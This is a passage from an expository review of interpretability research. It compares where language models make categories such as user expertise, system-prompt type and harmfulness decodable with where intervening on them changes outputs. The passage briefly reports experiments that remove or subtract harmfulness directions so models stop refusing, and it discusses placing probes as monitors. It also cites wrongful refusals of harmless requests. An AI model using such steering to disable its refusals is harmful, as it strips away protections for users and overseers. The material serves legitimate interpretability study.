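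Probes decoded the partner's expertise most accurately in the early layers, and their accuracy fell to near chance before the midpoint of the model. Okamoto and Sarti then injected the difference between levels of expertise at various depths and measured the change in a fixed readout at a late layer. An injection at the layer where expertise was most decodable hardly changed the readout. Past the midpoint, the effect was more than ten times as large, and almost all of the injected difference reached the readout.

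A random control matched for content and a diagnostic that uses no probe both placed the transition at the same early layer, so the probe is unlikely to have created it. A third check used an attribute that was specified from the start instead of inferred, and it stayed decodable throughout the model. The probes can therefore read later layers, even though they fail to decode expertise there.

Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents expertise well before this information affects its answers. They present the result as an initial demonstration, based on one model and artificial conversations. The early signal might also be vocabulary. Experts use more technical terms, and Garg's classifiers, which used only wording, predicted the education of role-played users about as well as probes did. A text-only baseline for these conversations would show whether the model has an early representation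 of expertise that it could use later.

The readout is also taken inside the model. A change in it makes a change in the reply more likely, but the experiment would need to compare replies to show that the model explains things differently to a novice.

### Whether a late patch has an unfair advantage

A late patch could score higher just because it is closer to the readout. A difference injected at the readout layer is preserved in full, like the guaranteed 100 percent in the Colosseum example, so the effect has to approach its maximum at some depth. A whole activation patched in from another run also contains the results of everything the earlier layers did in that run. If those layers have already turned "novice" into "define the term first", a late patch transfers that decision along with the category.

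But distance alone shouldn't erase an early patch. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a difference δ injected at layer ℓ changes the activation at a later layer *L*, at the same position, by

$$\Delta h_L = \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta u_k$$

where Δ*u*~k~ is the change in what layer *k* adds. If the later layers ignored δ, every Δ*u*~k~ would be zero and δ would arrive intact from any depth. An early patch can fail because later layers cancel it, because the readout responds to a different direction from the one that carries expertise early on, or because activations grow with depth until δ is a tiny part of the total. The change of direction is plausible, since Henry found that the early and late directions for the same concept often have little in common.

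Attention can also restore what a patch has changed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. These models collect information in a summary token, and by the middle layers probes could read the count from it with over 90 percent accuracy. Patching that token changed the answer only when the patch was applied in the last layers, perhaps because attention in earlier layers was still bringing in information from the rest of the image. Evidence of expertise is similarly spread over a conversation, so the effect of patching an early layer could fade for the same reason if the patch leaves some of that evidence unchanged.

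The random control could help separate these explanations. If a random difference gains as much from late injection as the expertise difference does, the gap reflects how the network transmits any change. If it gains much less, the later layers process expertise differently from a random change. Agreement about the layer where the transition occurs does not distinguish between the two explanations.

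For other categories, intervening in later layers does not always have more effect. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) changed the direction that represents the size of numbers. This affected the model's comparisons when done in early layers but not in late ones, where the representation was still well organised. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) studied whether a text concerns the near or distant future, and *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images.

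| Category | Where it is readable | Where changing it has most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's expertise | Early layers, near chance before the midpoint | Past the midpoint |
| Number of objects, in the summary token | From the middle layers onward | Last layers |
| Part of speech of a hidden word, in BERT | Best towards the last layers | Around layer 3 and at layer 12 |
| Size of numbers | Still well organised in late layers | Early layers |
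| Near or distant future | Increasingly separated with depth in most models | Where the separation is forming |
| Vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B | All 32 layers, at 100% | Layer 5 |

There is no fixed order in which a category becomes readable and begins to affect the answer, and some of the differences between results come from the interventions. The experiments on number size and Chameleon-7B changed activations along a single direction, which is not guaranteed to have an effect near the output. Function vectors also lose their effect in late layers. "Encoded early, used late" may be true of inferred expertise in one model without being a general rule.

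### Acting where a probe finds nothing

Expertise may still matter past the midpoint, where a probe performs near chance, if the information has taken a form that no straight boundary separates. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a small neural network could identify the answer in sequence problems with 91 percent accuracy from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while a linear readout reached 60 percent only at layer 20 of 26. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the network had special training and the linear readout was the model's own output step. A linear readout with some training found the information two to five layers earlier than the output step did, but a gap remained.

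The model may also have replaced the category with its consequences for the reply. In a hypothetical example, a novice's question might lead the model to prepare a worked example if the topic is statistics, but a definition if it is biology. Expertise would affect both replies, but no single direction would separate novices from experts across topics. A probe might then detect that the model is about to define a term, even if a probe for expertise fails.

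The information could also be at a position that the probe doesn't read, or be such a small part of the activation that the probe would need far more examples to find it. The experiment may not even rule out that the information is absent. Injecting a difference shows how later layers respond to it, but an ordinary conversation might not produce a difference that large at that depth. Removing the information about expertise at the same layers, in conversations where it affects the reply, would test whether the model depends on it there.

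### System prompts that are readable at every layer

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, also from September 2026, Usama and Chang found that the type of system prompt remained readable at every layer of 14 models, with probe accuracy always above 85 percent. Using 20 system prompts and 100 queries, they also counted the layers at which adding a system prompt clearly changed the pattern of similarities between activations.

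| Category of system prompt | Example | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 45% |
| Domain | A cardiologist | 26% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about hacking | 7% |
| Minimal | A helpful assistant | 5% |

The readable category clearly differs from the changed geometry, but the probe could achieve its high accuracy just by recognising which of 19 fixed texts had been added. Its input was the difference between the activations with and without the system prompt, and the same 19 non-empty prompts appeared in training and test. Testing the probe on system prompts absent from training would show whether the models represent "safety instruction" as a category.

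Usama and Chang used patching to test whether the changed layers affect the output. They replaced the activations at the five most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. In 16 of 17 models, patching the most changed layers had more effect on how much of the output looked like code. In the three largest models, it shifted that share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least changed.

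A larger effect is to be expected, since replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can hardly change anything. Closeness to the output is a problem here too, because in several model families the sharpest change came in the last 6 percent of the depth. All ten test queries asked for Python code, so the patching is weak evidence about safety instructions. In the study, "You have no restrictions" also affected almost the same layers as instructions to refuse. But the measure records only how much the geometry changes, not in which direction, so instructions with opposite effects on the reply could have identical profiles.

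### Where to monitor and where to intervene

A monitor that only detects a category can use the layer where a probe is most accurate on new data, even if the model doesn't use the category there. In Okamoto and Sarti's model, that would be an early layer. A developer who wanted the model to give simpler explanations would probably have to intervene past the middle layer. If the developer instead chose the layer where the probe is most accurate, steering would have little effect, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the user's expertise.

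Predicting what the model will do may require a separate reading from the one that identifies the category. Since harmfulness and refusal are readable at different tokens, a monitor that reads both could flag requests that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer. The choice of component matters as well as the layer. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, the attention heads that best encoded the time horizon were almost entirely different from those with a causal effect.

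A good starting point for interventions may be just after the peak, the layer where a concept's classes are furthest apart. In *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026) removed concepts such as negation at the peak and at the layer just after the peak zone where the concept's direction had stopped rotating. The later layer worked better in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. Removing negation from GPT-2-XL left 59 percent of the original separation when done at the peak and 31 percent when done one layer later.

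This measure may also favour later layers. BERT's later layers could restore a property that researchers had removed, and removing it later leaves fewer layers to restore it. The later layer did better in 74 percent of combinations for models with standard attention heads but in only 44 percent for Gemma models, so a developer needs to test several layers in the model at hand.

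## Does a readable category show that the model understands the input?

It takes six steps to get from a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones to the conclusion that the model understands which requests are dangerous. Each step needs evidence that the previous one doesn't supply.

1. *The labels can be predicted.* A probe has to beat chance, and a shuffled-label control, on prompts it was not trained on.
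2. *The activations carry more than telltale words.* The probe has to beat a text-only baseline on prompts from new sources, where many harm probes fail.
3. *The model uses the category.* Changing the category in the activations has to affect the reply more than a random change of the same size does.
4. *The activations represent the category.* The reply has to change in the way the category predicts, and some of the model's mistakes should come from activations that have the category wrong.
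5. *The category is robust.* It has to survive rewording and translation, change when a small edit makes the request harmful, and lead to the right conclusions in unfamiliar cases.
6. *The model understands the message.* This needs a premise that no experiment can supply, namely that understanding is nothing more than the first five steps.

Researchers sometimes go straight from the first step to the fourth. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

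Inferring understanding from a readable category also means generalising from one property of a message to the whole message. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an ordinary probe finds a concept such as "cat" rather than a claim such as "the cat sat on the mat". A model could correctly class "My neighbour poisoned my dog, what should I do?" as harmless without representing whose dog it was.

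### Three criteria, applied to harmfulness

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for steps two to four. Under these tests, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

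A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the model carries **information** about the category, but the model need not use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although the tree does nothing with it.

**Use.** The test is an intervention *a* that removes the information about harmfulness and leaves everything else in place. If *g* is a probe for harmfulness and *g*~Y~ a probe for some other property, such as topic, the intervention has to satisfy

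$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

*H* is the uncertainty of a probe's prediction, and *D*~KL~ measures how much two predictions differ. The first condition should hold for every probe that might resemble how later layers read the information. Nobody can check them all, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The reply then has to get worse in an expected way. If a model usually refuses to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia, it should become less likely to refuse but still write about bleach and ammonia. If it writes about gardening instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

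The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to this test. With its general features for harmful requests removed, the model stopped refusing but kept to the topic, as the criterion requires, and wrote a safety notice about the same two products. A stricter version would also check other properties with probes and repeat the test on many prompts.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts from a mistake, such as the model refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. The researcher then shifts the activation so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label, "harmless", while leaving other properties unchanged. If the model now answers the question, the original activation misrepresented the request as harmful.

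A wrong refusal does not prove that the model miscategorised the request. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests that models wrongly refused still grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the instruction. The models may have categorised these requests correctly and gone wrong later. A wrong probe prediction does not prove miscategorisation either, because the probe may be at fault.

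The closest thing to a test of this criterion for harmfulness induces a mistake instead of explaining one the model made on its own. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction from the models' activations on a request to make a bomb, the models answered that a bomb could not cause harm. The wrong category produced the matching error, which shows that misrepresentation is possible, but not that it causes the mistakes models make without interference.

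Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is needed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it and applies it to a small network that compares faces. If the network's internal state marks two different expressions as the same, and this makes its final answer wrong, it is natural to say that the network misrepresented the expressions.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to count as a representation: the state carries information, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The possibility of error is not one of the conditions. Yetman also denies that representation has to bring success, since someone who consistently reads a map the wrong way round gets lost but is still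 using a map. By the same reasoning, a model trained to help only with harmful requests would still represent harmfulness.

### A test that ignores the activations

The fifth step concerns robustness, which researchers can also study without examining a model's internals. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, define understanding entirely by a model's responses. Under their definition, a model understands users' intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different intents produce different distributions. A looser version lets an evaluator decide which responses are equivalent, so that "three" and "3" count as one answer.

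To vary the wording without changing the intent, they translated each prompt through a series of very different languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in the responses into three shares:

$$\mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid I]\big) + \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathbb{E}[v \mid p])\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big] = 1$$

Here *I* is the intent, *p* is the prompt and *v* is the value of a response, rescaled so that its total variance is 1. The first share comes from changes in intent and the second from changes in phrasing. The third is the variation left when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If a model understands intent, the first share should be large and the second small.

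Kunievsky and Evans tested five Llama and Gemma models on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Larger models usually had a higher intent share than smaller ones in the same family, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The shares for intent, phrasing and randomness add up to one, so the first two can both rise only if the third falls, and part of the improvement may be less randomness.

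The shares also depend on which intents the researchers compare. Suppose a model advises arriving two hours before a domestic flight and four hours before an international one. The variance between the intents is 1. If phrasing and chance each add 0.25, the intent share is 1 divided by 1.5, or 67 percent. If the second intent were instead a short international flight with an average answer of three hours, the variance between intents would be 0.25 and the intent share would drop to 33 percent, even though the model would be no more sensitive to wording than before.

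The test has two further problems with harmful requests. A model that gives the same standard refusal to requests for malware and for poison fails the condition that different intents must produce different responses, even if it distinguishes the two perfectly. The second problem is that a crude filter could pass by refusing any message that contains both "bleach" and "ammonia". Translating a message into another language and back will usually preserve both words, so the filter would respond consistently to every version, and differently once "ammonia" became "water". Researchers would have to look inside the system, or try a much wider range of prompts, to distinguish the filter from a model that represents the danger.

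Kunievsky and Evans designed the measure to ignore whether answers are correct. A model trained on economic data from 2020 might give the same outdated answer to every version of a question about 2023. It would be wrong about the economy but could still have understood the question.

### Whether activations contain more than the model says

One might expect a model that understands a category to be able to name it. Choo and colleagues compared probes with the models' own labels for whether a request requires outside information, processing, or a change in the world. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 920 ordinary test requests.

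| Requirement | Probe | Label stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 97% | 79% |
| Processing, such as a calculation | 97% | 89% |
| Change in the world | 99% | 98% |
| All three correct | 94% | 68% |

Choo and colleagues call the capability structure "structured but silent". Across the four models, every stated label was correct for 54 to 69 percent of requests, at least 25 percentage points below the probes. In Llama, the probe got everything right and the stated labels did not on 30 percent of requests, while the reverse happened on 4 percent.

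The text-only baselines make the result less striking. The best one, which uses counts of words and letter sequences, got all three labels right 86 percent of the time, beating Llama's stated labels by 18 points. Word counts don't contain an understanding that the model fails to express, so the probe's higher score isn't enough to show that the activations do. Like the probe, the baseline learned from far more labelled examples than the model saw, which probably explains most of the 26-point gap between the probe and the stated labels. The activations account for the remaining 8 points.

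The gap is also widest where the labels depend most on a convention. For example, a question about Cristiano Ronaldo's current club is labelled as needing outside information, although a model may have an answer from training. The gap almost disappears for labels of whether a request changes the world, which depend simply on the request's verb.

Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools. In Harding's terms, the study gives good evidence that the models have information about what a request requires, but no evidence of use or misrepresentation.

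A second study, *Correctness Is a Direction*, examines whether a model's activations reveal the right answer to a question when its output doesn't. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) appended right and wrong answers to each of 50 questions. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, and used the resulting direction to choose among the options for new questions.

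In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored 45 to 80 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Choosing the option whose words the model assigned the highest probability scored 35 to 48 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid confident falsehoods, this method scored 72 to 81 percent and the word probabilities 29 to 40 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the activations contained more information about correctness than the models' outputs reflected.

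But word probabilities are a poor measure of how a model would answer, because they favour common phrases and the model is never shown the options side by side. The October 2026 version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models and compares the activations with answers the models gave by option letter. Except on TruthfulQA, the activations did worse than the best lettered output.

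The exception may be due more to TruthfulQA than to hidden knowledge. In the first version, a direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved TruthfulQA scores by 5 to 13 points, while one learned from TruthfulQA improved them by at least 38. Most of the gain therefore depended on something specific to that test, which could be the way its true answers are worded.

Other comparisons also find small gains or none from using activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for freely written answers, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

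The same paper does contain a case where the activations held more information about the correct answer than the model's output did. Models had to judge a claim about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and the claim alone gave no clue to whether it was true. On short paths, a probe of the activations scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance. A model's activations can therefore contain a partial result that its answer doesn't fully reflect.

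The two October studies are compatible, despite their titles. The text of a request contains all the evidence about what the request requires. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that a model need not represent the relation between its answer and the world. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The studies also differed in how they elicited answers from the models. Armstrong and colleagues found that the advantage of using activations mostly disappeared when compared with a better way of asking the model. The gap that Choo and colleagues found might also shrink if the models received more examples or training on the labels.

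Asking a model for a judgement can also create the information that researchers hope to find. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a readout predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the answer and 0.812 after a question asking the model to judge it. Adding the readout's direction shifted the verdict in all 14 combinations of model and dataset when the choices were "Yes" and "No". The readout is therefore tied to a judgement that the model makes, but part of that judgement forms only when the model is asked for it.

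A successful probe also doesn't show that the information is specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training one classifier on a model's own activations and others on different models' activations for the same questions. If all the classifiers predict equally well whether the first model will answer correctly, they may be detecting how hard the question is.

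### Information that no linear probe finds

A poor probe score doesn't prove that a property is absent or unusable, though Belinkov notes that researchers often read it that way. Harmfulness provides a simple counterexample. Suppose a layer records two numbers. The first is +1 if the sender wants to bring something about and −1 if the sender wants to prevent it. The second is +1 if that thing is bad and −1 if it is good.

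| What the sender wants | Something bad (+1) | Something good (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| To bring it about (+1) | Harmful: start a house fire | Harmless: get an ambulance |
| To prevent it (−1) | Harmless: prevent a house fire | Harmful: keep an ambulance away |

If the four kinds of request are equally common, harmful and harmless requests both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No straight boundary classifies more than three of the four kinds correctly. But multiplying the two numbers gives the category exactly, and a later feed-forward block could compute something equivalent. A linear probe would therefore perform badly at this layer, even though the layer's activations contain all the information needed to determine the category.

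It is less clear whether the model has already categorised the request. A more powerful classifier would find the category, but with enough training it might also work out the category from the text. Harding prefers linear probes because there is evidence that later layers often read information linearly, but accepts that this preference can be wrong in particular cases.

It might be harder to tell from a larger model's activations whether it can answer a question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained linear probes on a single activation taken before the reply to separate questions a model could answer from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. The best AUROC was 0.953 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 in Gemma-4-31B, although the largest model could answer more questions. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and each model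 had its own set of known and unknown questions.

A model's behaviour can show that it has information that probes can't find. If its replies reliably change with a category across new wordings, and nothing else in the prompts explains the change, the model must carry the relevant information in some form. A failed probe is therefore evidence against one way of storing the category, but much weaker evidence about whether the model understands the message.

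### Correlation with labels, or all there is to understanding

Some researchers think understanding requires nothing beyond the first five steps. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that whether a system has concepts depends on what it does and why, not on how it stores them. On this view, a model understands that a request is harmful if its harm category survives rewording, changes the reply as expected and explains the model's mistakes. People judge one another's understanding in much the same way, by what others say and do in new situations, without first looking for concepts in their neurons. Yetman supports part of this view, arguing that language models rely at least partly on representations and do more than look up memorised text, but takes no position on whether such representations amount to understanding.

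Sceptics reply that every test starts from human labels. People decide which training prompts are harmful, and a probe succeeds if something in the activations varies with their decisions. The probe may be detecting "requests that assistants usually refuse", a category that largely coincides with harmfulness in the data. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* therefore requires that a system's operations respond to what a state is about, not only to the state's place in a statistical pattern.

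The objection is strong where researchers have only a probe, as with the capability requirements of a request, but weaker for harmfulness. If models represented only what assistants refuse, adding the harmfulness direction should not have made them generate claims that baking a cake could cause harm. Alarming words also don't easily explain the bleach example, since neither product is alarming by itself. But warnings about mixing them are common, so the model may have learned to associate the pair with danger. It would be better evidence of understanding if the model detected a danger that it had to infer from chemistry.

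Even that result would not settle the whole disagreement. A sceptic can say that a model that has only processed text about toxic gas does not understand what the gas is. Harding avoids this question by defining representation relative to a task. That definition is enough for a system that filters harmful requests, because the filter only has to get the category right. But "understands" usually means more than that, and people who disagree about how much more can accept every result about harmfulness and still disagree about whether the model understands the input.
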